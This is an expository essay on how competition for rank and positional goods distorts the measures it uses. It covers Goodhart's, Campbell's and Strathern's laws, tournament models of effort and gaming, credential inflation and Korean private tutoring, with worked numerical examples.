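# How competition for rank and positional goods distorts the measures it relies on

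## Positional goods, rankings and measures used as targets

Many rewards, such as a seat at a selective university, a championship title or the top slot in a list, go to whoever is ahead of the others. The people who award them can rarely observe the quality they care about, so they rank competitors on something they can measure. Competitors respond to the measure, which can change how well it tracks that quality.

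Suppose 1,000 people apply to a university, all sit the same test, and the university admits the 150 with the highest results. The admissions officers want students who will learn a lot from the teaching, which is the *purpose* the measure should serve. They cannot see in advance how much an eighteen-year-old will learn over three years, so they use the test as a *proxy*, an observable measure that takes the place of the purpose. An applicant's result on the proxy, say 640 points, is her *score*. Her place in the order of all 1,000 scores is her *rank*, and only the rank decides whether she gets in. With the same knowledge and the same 640 points, she might come 140th one year and be admitted, but come 160th the next and be rejected.

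She can raise her score by learning the subject. She can also raise it by drilling the question formats of past papers, or by paying somebody to sit the test for her. Drilling breaks no rule and impersonation does, but both are *gaming*: they raise the score by means that do not serve the purpose. If enough applicants game the test, and some do it better than others, the order of scores drifts away from the order of ability to learn. *Proxy failure* is the general name for such a divergence, partial or complete, once rewards or selection depend on the proxy. (The phrase "metric distortion", which would seem to fit, already names an unrelated idea in voting theory, where it measures how far the winner under a voting rule can fall short of the best candidate.)

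### What makes a good positional

A seat at this university is also a *positional good*, a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) with a slightly different meaning, and Drissen's *A Losing Game* traces the change. For Hirsch, a good was positional if its total amount could not grow and access to it depended on a person's income relative to other people's. Economic growth puts more material goods within everyone's reach, but it does not produce more beachfront or more Rembrandts. Hirsch also included goods that are scarce for social reasons. A political party could split its leader's work among a team, but much of the post's appeal is that only one person can hold it.

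In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift redefined positional goods in terms of value rather than access. On their account, a good is positional when its value to the holder depends on her place in the distribution of that good. Hirsch's definition includes the leadership post but not the degree that helps somebody win it, since universities can always award more degrees. Brighouse and Swift's includes both, because a master's degree helps a candidate less when more of her rivals have one. Their definition now dominates the philosophical literature and is more useful for thinking about rankings.

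People sometimes value relative standing because they enjoy it. A house bigger than the neighbours' confers status, and an owner who does not care about status loses little enjoyment when the neighbours build an extension. In education, relative standing matters even to people who do not care about prestige. If an employer with one vacancy hires the best-qualified candidate, every candidate's degree is worth less whenever a rival gets a better one. Hirsch also saw this effect: as people spend more on formal education, a given amount of it does less to help its holder get a senior job. A change of attitude would therefore ease competition over houses somewhat, but an applicant who stopped caring about prestige would still need the university place. Most goods are only partly positional. A house keeps the rain off however large the others are, and a chemistry course teaches chemistry however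 many people take it.

Rank is the extreme case, and its supply is fixed by arithmetic. If *n* applicants are ranked from 1 for the best score to *n* for the worst, with no ties, each rank appears exactly once. The ranks therefore always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which for 1,000 applicants is 500,500, whatever the scores are. An applicant who climbs from 160th to 140th passes twenty people, and each of them drops one place. The one who was 150th is now 151st and loses his seat. Economists call this kind of loss, which a competitor imposes on others by moving ahead of them, a *positional externality*. If all 1,000 applicants gain 50 points, their ranks stay the same and the same 150 get in. The university could build more lecture halls and admit 200, but only 150 of the 1,000 can be in the top 15 per cent.

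In a contest for rank, one side can gain only if another loses, but the amounts may differ. Drissen therefore calls such contests "win-lose" rather than "zero-sum", the description used by Hirsch and many later writers, which means that gains and losses cancel exactly. Drissen argues, rightly it seems, that this holds for places in the order but hardly ever for what the places are worth to people. For example, the applicant who moves up may have wanted this university all her life, while the one she displaces has an equally good offer elsewhere. Whether a contest does good or harm overall therefore doesn't follow from the fixed supply of rank, and depends partly on what the competitors spend trying to pass each other.

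### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers one vocabulary for the admissions test and similar cases in many fields. A *regulator* pursues a *goal* (the paper's word for the purpose) by rewarding or selecting *agents* on the basis of a *proxy*, an output or property of each agent that approximates the goal. In university admissions, the admissions office is the regulator and the applicants are the agents.

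Their leading example comes from Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents brought in thousands. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed, and some people set up rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their stock, and the city had more rats than ever. In this example, the officials were the regulator, the residents were the agents, fewer rats was the goal and tails were the proxy. These roles do not require people or awareness, so a peahen that chooses mates by their plumage is also a regulator.

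John and colleagues think it is very difficult, and often impossible, for a regulator to skip the proxy and reward the goal itself, for three reasons. The regulator usually cannot observe the goal directly (nobody could count rats continuously, for example). It cannot foresee everything agents might do. It also has to choose between options, and choosing consistently between any two requires putting them all in order, which amounts to a single scale. This last reason matters most for rankings. An admissions office may read essays, hold interviews and weigh references, but if it admits people in order of merit, it still produces one list, and that list is a proxy like the test.

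John and colleagues' central claim is that rewarding an imperfect proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal. This requires that the proxy have consequences for the agents and that there be ways to raise it without advancing the goal. Most settings meet the second condition. For example, reading widely outside the syllabus may make someone a better student without raising her test score, drilling raises the score but does little else, and studying the syllabus does some of both. The university hopes that its test will encourage study, but it rewards points from drilling and study equally, and actions that raise only the proxy often seem to be easier. John and colleagues expect divergence to become more likely as the system becomes more complex, though they describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

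Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, because other forces may offset it. Some proxies depend so directly on the goal that agents cannot fake them; biologists call such signals indices. A regulator may be able to tolerate some noise. It may also face selection itself, as when a firm that promotes the wrong people loses business to one that promotes the right ones. Institutions that face little such selection can keep a bad proxy for a long time. These offsetting forces make the claim that proxies come under pressure more believable than the popular slogan about measures and targets, but also harder to test, because whenever a measure keeps working, one can say afterward that some opposing force must have been strong enough.

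### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The sentence usually quoted as Goodhart's law is not Goodhart's own. Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, was talking about the money supply. His first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) begins in the early 1970s, when central banks started to set monetary targets to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in the economy) that had had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

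Goodhart meant his law as a humorous throwaway line, and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. What he observed also has other possible explanations. He grants that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed some of the relationships anyway. A central bank that picks the aggregate with the best record out of several will also often pick one whose record was partly luck. socialscience.international's *Charles Goodhart* quotes another wording from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*. This version is narrower, because it applies only where a government relies on the regularity, and bolder, because it drops the "tend to".

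Goodhart compares his law with the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. He thinks his own law is broader because it also covers the authority's behaviour. An authority that has announced a target wants to be seen to meet it, so it may adjust its own conduct or knowingly let those it regulates manipulate the result.

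The American psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the likelier it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws. He illustrated the first, which concerns the indicator itself, with Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census. Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, but until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions, so few people had had a reason to tamper with it.

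Campbell's police example shows how pressure on a measure can distort both the measure and the process it monitors. Where officials judged police departments by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, some departments did not record complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. The pressure also affected punishment, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell draws on, believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. He made the same two criticisms of entrance examinations and of achievement tests, which he thought were informative under normal teaching but harmful once scores became the aim of the teaching.

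The famous sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities. She was adapting *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996), which had already extended Goodhart's remark to "every measure which becomes a target". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which is less useful for telling students apart the more everyone expects them to get one.

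The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is that a correlation tends to break down when it is used for control, which leaves open whether anything else is harmed. Campbell also describes damage to the activity itself. Strathern's claim is that the measure no longer distinguishes between the things it measures. Only hers is unhedged, since Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell described a matter of degree. The hedged versions are easier to defend, and John and colleagues likewise use "proxy failure" for a divergence between proxy and goal that may be only partial. Later writers on AI have divided Goodhart's law into four variants.

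### Payment per unit, pass mark and rank

None of these statements is about rank. For example, a central bank can miss its monetary target without losing to another central bank. Separating three ways of attaching a reward to a score helps show what competition for position adds.

A *payment per unit* gives the agent a fixed amount for each point. The Hanoi bounty paid one cent per tail, however many tails the neighbours brought in. If the university paid a scholarship of £10 per point, an applicant who went from 640 to 650 would earn another £100, whatever her rivals scored.

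With a *fixed pass mark*, the whole reward depends on reaching one score. If the mark is 645, those ten points earn her the whole reward and the next fifty add nothing. Here too, her rivals' scores do not affect her result, and in principle all 1,000 applicants could pass. Strathern's upper second is close to this type and shows its weakness, which is that passing carries little information when nearly everyone passes. The regulator can respond by raising the mark, and agents can respond by finding more points. John and colleagues call this spiral inflation and suggest that it has driven up school grades.

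When a reward depends on *rank*, such as a place in the top 15 per cent, the value of ten extra points depends on how everyone else scores. A candidate who gains ten points may pass twenty people, or nobody if the others have also gained ten. A candidate who misses the last seat by one point is no better off than one who misses it by a hundred. Economists call a contest that rewards rank rather than the amount achieved a *tournament*.

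Tournaments tend to inflate scores because only relative performance counts, but inflation alone does not make the scores a worse proxy. If drilling adds 50 points to every score, the order stays the same and the test picks the same 150 people. The ranking becomes less accurate when some applicants can gain more from gaming than others, for instance because only some can pay for a coach, or when drilling takes time they would have spent learning. Applicants have an incentive to drill whether or not it distorts the ranking. An applicant who faces a pass mark of 645 can stop once she is safely above it, but one who needs to be in the top 150 cannot know what score is enough until she knows how the others have done.

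## Why competitors escalate when only relative position pays

The standard model of competition for rank comes from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which examines what happens when a firm pays workers by rank instead of output. Two contestants are enough to show why competitors escalate.

### A tournament with two contestants

Ann and Ben are competing for one promotion. Each gets a score equal to effort plus luck, where luck is anything they cannot control, such as a difficult client or a week of flu. The burden of effort *a* is *a*²/2, so each extra bit is more tiring than the last. Whoever has the higher score gets *W* more than the other.

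A little extra effort changes the result only when the two competitors would otherwise finish nearly level, so it matters more when close finishes are common than when luck usually separates them by a wide margin. The rate at which Ann's chance of winning rises with her effort, written *h*, is the probability density of the difference in luck at the current gap in scores.

Extra effort is therefore worth *Wh* per unit to Ann and costs her *a* per unit, the slope of *a*²/2, so she adds effort until *a* = *Wh*. Ben faces the same trade-off and chooses the same effort.

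With *W* = 10 and *h* = 0.1, both choose an effort of 1 and each bears a cost of 0.5. Since their efforts are equal, the odds are still even, as they would be if neither had made any effort. Both would be 0.5 better off if they agreed to make none, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement, since each gains by working regardless of what the other does.

A bigger prize raises effort, and so does a more accurate measure. Suppose the difference in luck is equally likely to be anything between −5 and +5, which gives *h* = 0.1. If a better test halves that range, *h* doubles to 0.2. Ann and Ben now each choose an effort of 2 and spend 2 on it, four times as much as before, for the same even chance of winning. A large gap in ability usually lowers effort, because luck rarely closes the gap, so *h* is small and both contestants can slacken.

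### When the effort is wasted

The contest is not necessarily wasteful, because the effort may be useful. Suppose each unit of effort adds output worth *v* to the firm. An extra unit from Ann raises her chance of promotion by *h* and lowers Ben's by the same amount, so he loses the expected prize money she gains. His loss is the positional externality, and she has no reason to take it into account. Her gain and his loss cancel out, so the extra unit adds only *v*. The efficient effort is therefore *a* = *v*, while the contestants choose *a* = *Wh*.

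If *v* = 1, the two are equal. Each contestant produces 1 at a cost of 0.5, and no other effort would do better. If *v* = 0.4, each produces 0.4 at the same cost of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.1. An effort of 0.4 would produce 0.16 at a cost of 0.08, for a gain of 0.08. Competition for rank is wasteful only when *Wh* exceeds *v*. When *Wh* is below *v*, contestants do too little, and a larger prize would help. Even a wasteful contest can be better than no effort, since the net value is positive as long as *Wh* is less than twice *v*. With *v* = 0.6, for example, the contest yields 0.1 per person where 0.18 was possible.

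Lazear and Rosen themselves judged tournaments favourably. An employer who sets the value of a promotion can choose *W* so that *Wh* equals *v* (with *v* = 0.4, a prize of 4). Risk-neutral workers then make the same efficient effort as if the firm paid them for each unit of output, and Lazear and Rosen find that some risk-averse workers would even prefer to be paid by rank.

In many contests, though, nobody sets *W* with this in mind, so *Wh* equals *v* only by luck. No one chose the difference in lifetime earnings between the applicants who came 150th and 151st, and the university that runs the test does not bear the burden of preparing for it.

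### When the order survives the effort

Ann and Ben are equally able, so their contest cannot show who is better. A university mainly wants its test to show this, and the test might be worth having even if preparing for it taught nobody anything. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) gives conditions under which a test still picks the right people after everyone has prepared.

In Liu and colleagues' model, a school admits a fixed share of a very large population of applicants. An applicant's score is her skill multiplied by a function of her effort. More effort is more burdensome, equally so for all applicants, and luck plays no part. The model is in equilibrium when no applicant could do better by changing only her own effort. They prove that in every equilibrium, each applicant gets the same reward as if the school had ranked everyone by skill before anyone made an effort. They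 call this *rank preservation*. It holds because a more skilled applicant can reach any given score with less effort than a less skilled one, so any score worth reaching for the less skilled applicant is also worth reaching for the more skilled one.

The applicants' ranking stays the same, but the effort can be a heavy burden. Each successful applicant has to work just hard enough that nobody below the line would gain by overtaking her. Liu and colleagues illustrate the model with skill spread evenly from zero upwards, a score that rises with the square root of effort, and a burden that rises with the square of effort. If a school takes the top 15 per cent of such applicants, the last one admitted bears a burden equal to the full value of the place. The best applicant's burden is 52 per cent of that value, and the average among those admitted is about 73 per cent. The school would have admitted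 the same people if they had all eased off together. Applicants below the line make no effort in this model because luck plays no part and they know they will fail. Real applicants often don't know this, so the effort of those who fail adds to the total.

Rank preservation depends heavily on its assumptions, and real admissions violate most of them. Liu and colleagues relax one by giving half the applicants a better environment, such as a richer school, which multiplies whatever score they would otherwise get. With effort included, applicants then rank in order of skill times environment. If the advantage is 10 per cent and skill is spread evenly as before, an advantaged applicant at the 82nd percentile of skill ties with a disadvantaged one at the 90th. Disadvantaged applicants who get in had to work harder than equally skilled advantaged rivals for the same place.

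Combining several skills into one score can also change who comes out ahead. Suppose maths and languages count equally, and one applicant starts with 60 in each while another starts with 90 in maths and 20 in languages. The first applicant leads at the start, with an average of 60 to the other's 55. But if returns to effort are constant and an hour of either subject is equally tiring, each applicant does best to put all her effort into her strongest subject, because effort multiplies the skill she already has. The applicants then finish in order of their best single skill, so the specialist wins. Liu and colleagues describe their results on several skills as preliminary, and with diminishing returns to effort there may be no simple rule for who ends up ahead.

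Rank preservation is still a useful benchmark because it separates waste from distortion. Competitors can spend most of what a prize is worth without making the ranking any less accurate. Their model leaves out gaming because it treats all effort as useful to the school.

### Helmets, doping and arms races

Some efforts to get ahead add nothing to the purpose, so *v* is zero and any amount is too much. The economist Thomas Schelling described such a case in 1973. Most ice hockey players went without helmets although they knew the danger, and players said they would happily wear them if the league required everyone to. The usual explanation is that a bareheaded player sees and hears slightly better. When everyone is bareheaded, no one gains an advantage over the others, but players still suffer the head injuries.

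Some players may have gone without helmets because they were afraid of looking timid. If they feared being the only one in a helmet, that fear would disappear once most of the others wore one, and players would keep wearing them without a rule. The choice is a race for position only if playing bareheaded helps win games, because each player is then tempted to take the helmet off again however many others keep theirs on.

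Doping is a clearer example. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 10. Taking a drug raises an athlete's chance of winning by ten percentage points, whether or not the rival takes it, and damages the athlete's health by the equivalent of losing 0.5. In each cell below, the first number is the expected result for the athlete in the row and the second is the expected result for the rival.

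| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays clean** | 5, 5 | 4, 5.5 |
| **Dopes** | 5.5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Doping raises an athlete's payoff by 0.5 whatever the rival does. Both therefore dope and get 4.5, although each would get 5 if both stayed clean. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Ann and Ben face the same payoffs when they choose between an effort of 0 and an effort of 1. The dilemma exists only while the drug costs less than the extra chance of winning is worth, which here is 1. If it cost more, neither athlete would take it. The table also assumes that the drug helps both equally. If one athlete responds to it better, doping also changes who wins.

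The economist Robert Frank calls this pattern a *positional arms race* and finds it well beyond sport, especially in what people buy. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he considers the objection that other people's bigger houses and cars only hurt our feelings, and that governments shouldn't regulate envy. John Stuart Mill held that interfering with someone's freedom is justified only if their conduct harms others. Frank argues from market evidence that many positional externalities meet this test, because they do large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it.

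In *Relative Preferences*, the legal scholar McAdams argues that people competing for standing tend to sacrifice things others can't easily see. Neighbours can see a new car but rarely notice a safer job or an extra week of holiday, so somebody who cares about standing will give up some safety or leisure to pay for the car. If the neighbours make the same trade, everyone has the same standing as before and less safety or leisure. One of McAdams's examples is *karoshi*, the Japanese word for death from overwork, which he connects with competition among colleagues for rank and prestige. He allows that such rivalry is good for society in some narrow cases.

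The argument holds only if people care more about relative position for some goods than for others. If they cared as much about having more leisure than their neighbours as about having a better car, they would lose as much standing by giving up a week's holiday as they gained from the car, and they would have no reason to make the trade.

### What people say about relative income

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, tested for this difference with a survey of 12 questions. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 students, staff and faculty members at the Harvard School of Public Health received it. Each question offered a choice between a world where the respondent had more of something than other people and a world where she had twice as much as in the first but less than everyone else. For income, the choice might be between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and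 earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000. Forty-eight per cent chose the lower income and the higher standing.

The answers varied by good, roughly as the argument about arms races requires. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* reports that respondents cared most about relative position in their own attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. A 2005 follow-up, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, found that health and safety were among the least positional matters, and that answers were more positional for public goods than for private ones. The latter result is odd if people want relative standing mainly to show off their own possessions, because nobody can take personal credit for a public good such as a neighbourhood playground.

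Such a survey asks about a hypothetical choice that nobody faces, and people at a school of public health are not representative of the population. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is designed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. The first criticism seems right, so the exact figure of 48 per cent means little. The second is harder to accept, because someone who takes a better-paid job raises both her absolute and her relative income, and the choice does not show which she wanted. Someone who chose the first world may also have wanted practical advantages, such as being able to outbid other families for a house near a good school.

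Studies of well-being don't rely on hypothetical choices. In *Neighbors as Negatives*, Luttmer studies how neighbors' earnings relate to a person's own well-being, and concludes that the effect most likely comes from people caring about relative as well as absolute consumption. Several other studies in rich countries have similar findings, though results from developing countries are more mixed. Self-reported well-being has its own problems as data, but they differ from the problems with choices between imaginary worlds, so the agreement between the two kinds of evidence gives some support to the view that people care about relative position.

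Another objection is that people can judge themselves on many dimensions, as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A mediocre earner may be the best tenor in the choir and care more about that. This is a good reason to doubt that competition for esteem must make most people feel like losers, because they can drop out of one contest and take up another. Switching contests helps much less when someone needs a particular reward, such as a job with an employer who ranks candidates by their degrees.

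### Credential inflation

The same kind of race can push up the qualifications needed for a job. Suppose 100 people want 20 good jobs, and employers hire the best-qualified first. If only 20 of the 100 have a degree, a degree is enough. Once 60 have one, employers need another way to choose among them, and 20 people take a master's to move to the front. There are still 20 good jobs, and the same people may get them as before, but each has studied for another year or two. For the 40 who stopped at a degree, it is no longer enough to get a good job, though they would rank even lower without it. This is *credential inflation*, a rise in the qualifications employers demand for a job that has not changed. It can make people want a degree more even as the degree does less for them, because the penalty for not having one has grown.

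People may learn something in those extra years. If they do, the job may get done better, and employers may be asking for more because they now get more. Economists distinguish two accounts of why education pays. On the *human capital* account, it makes people more productive. On the *signalling* account, it mostly shows employers an ability that the student already had. Both accounts predict that graduates earn more, so high graduate wages are not evidence for one over the other. If everybody studies longer, the whole workforce becomes more productive on the human capital account, but not if education is purely a signal. In the tournament, the dispute is about the size of *v*, which is surely above zero for most courses but may be well below *Wh*. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Durst that found education to be positional in Germany, but that finding alone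 does not establish how large *v* is.

Xiao's own theoretical model shows that less competition does not always leave the competitors better off, even if their effort produces nothing. Whoever wins a place has to spend roughly as much money or effort as it takes to stay ahead of the next person down. When abilities are bunched together, the next person is close behind and winning uses up much of what the place is worth, so the participants as a group do better if places are handed out at random. When a few people are far more able than the rest, they can stay in front with little money or effort, and a strict ranking leaves the group better off than a lottery would. Xiao adds that an educational arms race can be best for society as a whole if education is productive enough.

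### Tutoring and births in Korea

The most detailed attempt to measure an educational arms race is *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024). About three quarters of South Korean schoolchildren have private tuition, many of them at *hagwons*, institutes where teenagers often study late into the evening. Families spend an average of 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education, although most children go to public schools. The paper connects this spending to the country's fertility rate, which was the lowest in the world in 2022, at 0.78 births per woman. If parents care how their children do relative to other people's children, each family's spending puts pressure on others to spend more, so children become more expensive and people have fewer of them.

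Kim and colleagues used hagwon closing times to test whether families respond to each other's spending. High spending throughout an area is not enough evidence, because a hard new exam could push up everyone's spending at once. Between 2009 and 2015, provinces differed in whether and when they imposed a 10 or 11 p.m. curfew on hagwons. The curfews mainly cut spending by richer families. Only about 15 per cent of students were in a hagwon at 10 p.m. or later, and students from poorer families were much less likely to be among them. If poorer families also spent less after a curfew, they were probably reacting to richer families.

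Poorer families did spend less. The study's estimates imply that when spending by the top 15 per cent of earners falls by a tenth, families in the lower half of the income distribution cut private tuition by around half a percentage point of their household expenditure, from an average of roughly 6 per cent. For low-income families, the basic estimate is 0.065, with a standard error of 0.014. But provinces tended to change their curfews at around the same time, and once the analysis allows for nationwide changes from year to year, the estimate drops to 0.049 with a standard error of 0.038, which is too imprecise to exclude zero. A curfew might also have affected poorer families directly, for instance if hagwons that lost their late classes changed their prices.

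Kim and colleagues built a model of the Korean economy in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each. Parents in the model compare their children with the most educated 15 per cent of the next generation. Kim and colleagues set the strength of this comparison to match a spillover of 0.039, at the cautious end of the estimates, and the share of poor families who have no children. When they switch the comparison off, average fertility rises from 1.92 to 2.45 children per woman, or 28 per cent. The baseline is higher than 0.78 because it describes the completed families of women born between 1970 and 1975. Education spending per child, as a share of income, falls by 63 per cent in the poorest fifth of families and by 38 per cent in the richest. Childlessness in the poorest fifth drops from 5.2 to 0.2 per cent.

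The 28 per cent figure comes from a model, since nobody has observed Korea without the comparison. It has also changed a good deal, from 15 per cent in Kim and colleagues' draft of April 2022. The evidence that families put some pressure on one another is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much that pressure affects births. Encouragingly, Kim and colleagues got similar results for most of the policies they tried when they used a version of the model in which parents compete for scarce college places and do not care about status as such.

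The objection that education builds skill applies here too. In the model, tuition makes children more productive as adults, so what parents spend is not simply lost. A 20 per cent tax on education spending would lower long-run output per head by about 10 per cent, partly because parents would also work less. Korean tutoring looks more like the case where *v* is 0.6 than the one where it is zero, though returns to private education in Korea are low by international comparison.

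Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, look for the same pattern elsewhere. Fertility tends to be lower in high-income countries where parents worry more about education and where intensive parenting is more common, and in US regions with stronger competition for college. Mahler and colleagues call these correlations suggestive. Places where parents compete hard over college may also have expensive housing or demanding careers, which could lower births on their own. By their count, only four high-income countries (the United States, Chile, Singapore and South Korea) have had a sizeable fall in fertility since 2000, and they do not expect a single cause to explain such different histories.

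## How effort moves from the purpose to the score

A teenager in a late class at a Korean hagwon may be learning algebra or how examiners like to phrase algebra questions. Both raise her score. The model of the tournament between Ann and Ben doesn't distinguish between them because it includes only one kind of effort, worth *v* per unit to the firm. To capture the difference, the model has to include a second kind of effort that raises the score but is worth nothing to the firm.

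### Gaming in the two-person tournament

Suppose the firm promotes whoever books more sales this year. Ann can look for new customers, or she can persuade existing ones to sign in December for what they would have bought in January anyway. Getting them to sign early is gaming. Each unit of gaming, *g*, or useful effort, *a*, adds one point to her score, so her score is *a* + *g* plus luck. The strain on her is still *a*²/2 from useful effort and *g*²/(2*k*) from gaming, where *k* is the ease of gaming. At *k* = 1, gaming is as tiring as the same amount of useful work, and at *k* = 0.5 it is twice as tiring.

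However Ann gets a point, it is worth *Wh* to her, the prize *W* times the rate *h* at which a point raises her chance of winning. She therefore sets *a* = *Wh*, as before. Each extra unit of gaming costs her *g*/*k*, so she games until *g*/*k* = *Wh*, which gives *g* = *kWh*.

With *Wh* = 1 and *v* = 1, the net value per person without gaming was 0.5. If *k* = 0.5, each contestant still produces 1 but also does 0.5 of gaming, at an extra cost of 0.25. Scores now average 1.5, a third of which is gaming, so anyone who looked only at the sales figures would think performance had risen by half. The net value per person has halved to 0.25, and neither contestant has gained anything because the odds are still even.

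A smaller prize raises the net value per person, which is *v*(*Wh*) − (1 + *k*)(*Wh*)²/2 and is highest when *Wh* = *v*/(1 + *k*). With these numbers, the best stakes are *Wh* = 2/3, which means a prize of about 6.7 instead of 10. Useful effort falls to 0.67 and gaming to 0.33, and the net value rises to 0.33. Lazear and Rosen's rule of setting *Wh* equal to *v* is right only when nobody can game. If people can game, no prize brings the net value back to 0.5.

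Lowering the stakes does not reduce the share of the score that comes from gaming, though. That share averages *k*/(1 + *k*) at any prize, because *a* and *g* rise and fall in proportion, so the firm's smaller score is still one-third gaming. The firm can change the share only by changing *k*. This result assumes that the first bit of gaming has almost no downside. If even a little gaming carried a risk of dismissal, low enough stakes would stop it altogether.

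Workers can game a score without competing for rank. A firm that paid £1 per point would get just as much gaming from workers who valued a pound at 1. But it would pay for every gamed point, so its wage bill would rise. A tournament prize costs the same however high the scores go, so a firm running a tournament has less reason to look into them.

### When the better gamer wins

Now suppose Ann and Ben are equally good at the job but not at gaming. Ann's *k* is 0.5 and Ben's is 2, perhaps because his customers have more flexible budgets. If *Wh* stays at 1, they do the same amount of useful work, but Ann does 0.5 units of gaming and Ben does 2. Her score averages 1.5 and his averages 3, and the gap is due entirely to his being better at moving sales into December. If the difference in luck is equally likely to be anything between −5 and +5, as in the earlier example, his lead of 1.5 gives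 him a 65 per cent chance of promotion.

Even a better worker can lose this way. If Ann's skill added one point to her score without any effort, she would still trail Ben by 0.5 points and lose more often than not. Ben's advantage from gaming grows with the prize, but Ann's advantage from skill does not, so halving the prize would cut his advantage to 0.75 points and put her slightly ahead.

Liu and colleagues show that effort leaves the order of skill intact, a result called rank preservation. It fails here because Ben can reach a given score with less effort for a reason unrelated to skill. If Ann had been better at both gaming and the work itself, gaming would have widened her lead and made it less likely that luck would overturn it.

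Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study the same problem in a more general model. People differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, or as gaming gets easier, their actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the underlying trait. Frankel and Kartik add that showing the actions to a new observer can leave existing observers worse informed. For example, if employers started asking for applicants' university admission scores, the stakes of the test would rise, and it might become a worse guide for the university even though the university had changed nothing.

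### How far to trust a gamed score

An organisation that knows people game its score can rely on it less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines how much less, in a model where the cost of gaming has the same form as Ann's. Take a bank that sets credit limits by a credit score. Borrowers differ in how reliable they are and in how easily they can raise their scores by opening and closing accounts. If a one-point difference in score means a one-point difference in reliability before anyone games, a naive bank responds one for one. Once borrowers start gaming, each point predicts a smaller difference in reliability. The bank therefore responds less, which reduces the gaming. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the bank's response settles at 0.7 per point, where a one-point difference in score predicts a 0.7-point difference in reliability.

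Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank does better if it commits to responding less than that, say 0.6. Borrowers then game the score less and it becomes more informative, so the data would now justify a response of 0.75, but the bank has to keep to 0.6. A bank with many competitors may not be able to, because rivals that make full use of the score will have an advantage over it. Frankel and Kartik see colleges that use SAT scores in the same position.

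The benefit of holding back can be small. Suppose reliability and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally widely. If the bank responds one for one to the score, its mean squared error is as large as if it had ignored the score, even after it corrects for the average amount of gaming. Letting the response settle removes 68 per cent of that error and the best commitment removes 71 per cent, so nearly all the benefit in this case comes from noticing the gaming.

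### Why a harder-to-game metric can attract more gaming

The bank could also try to make its score harder to game. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, a theoretical working paper from June 2026, Gans and Kominers find that this can backfire, depending on how the score is used. If evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, partly cleaning up the metric increases gaming whenever gameable variation dominates it. If evaluations allocate a fixed number of seats by rank, cleaning up the metric always reduces average gaming.

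The reason is that employers give more weight to a score they trust. An employer who knows that a score mostly reflects polish hardly lets it affect wages, so more polish earns a candidate very little. If the score becomes a better measure, the employer relies on it more, and each point raises wages by more. Candidates may then gain more than before from gaming the part that can still be gamed. In Gans and Kominers's terms, trust in the metric rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. Under ranking, the incentive doesn't depend on trust, because a university with 150 places gives them to the top 150 applicants whether it thinks its test is excellent or mediocre.

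A simpler example than their model reproduces both results. Each candidate's portfolio score is her skill plus some weight times her polish. Candidates start with different amounts of polish and can add more by gaming. Skill and initial polish are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, but initial polish varies three times as widely. When scores set wages, the employer pays each candidate a wage equal to her estimated skill. When scores set ranks, a fixed number of candidates get a place, and no candidate knows in advance how close she is to the cutoff. The last two columns give the return to a unit of gaming as a percentage of its value in the top row.

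| Weight on polish | Rise in estimated skill per point of score | Return to gaming, scores set wages | Return to gaming, scores set ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 154 | 88 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 167 | 75 |
| 1/10 | 0.92 | 92 | 30 |

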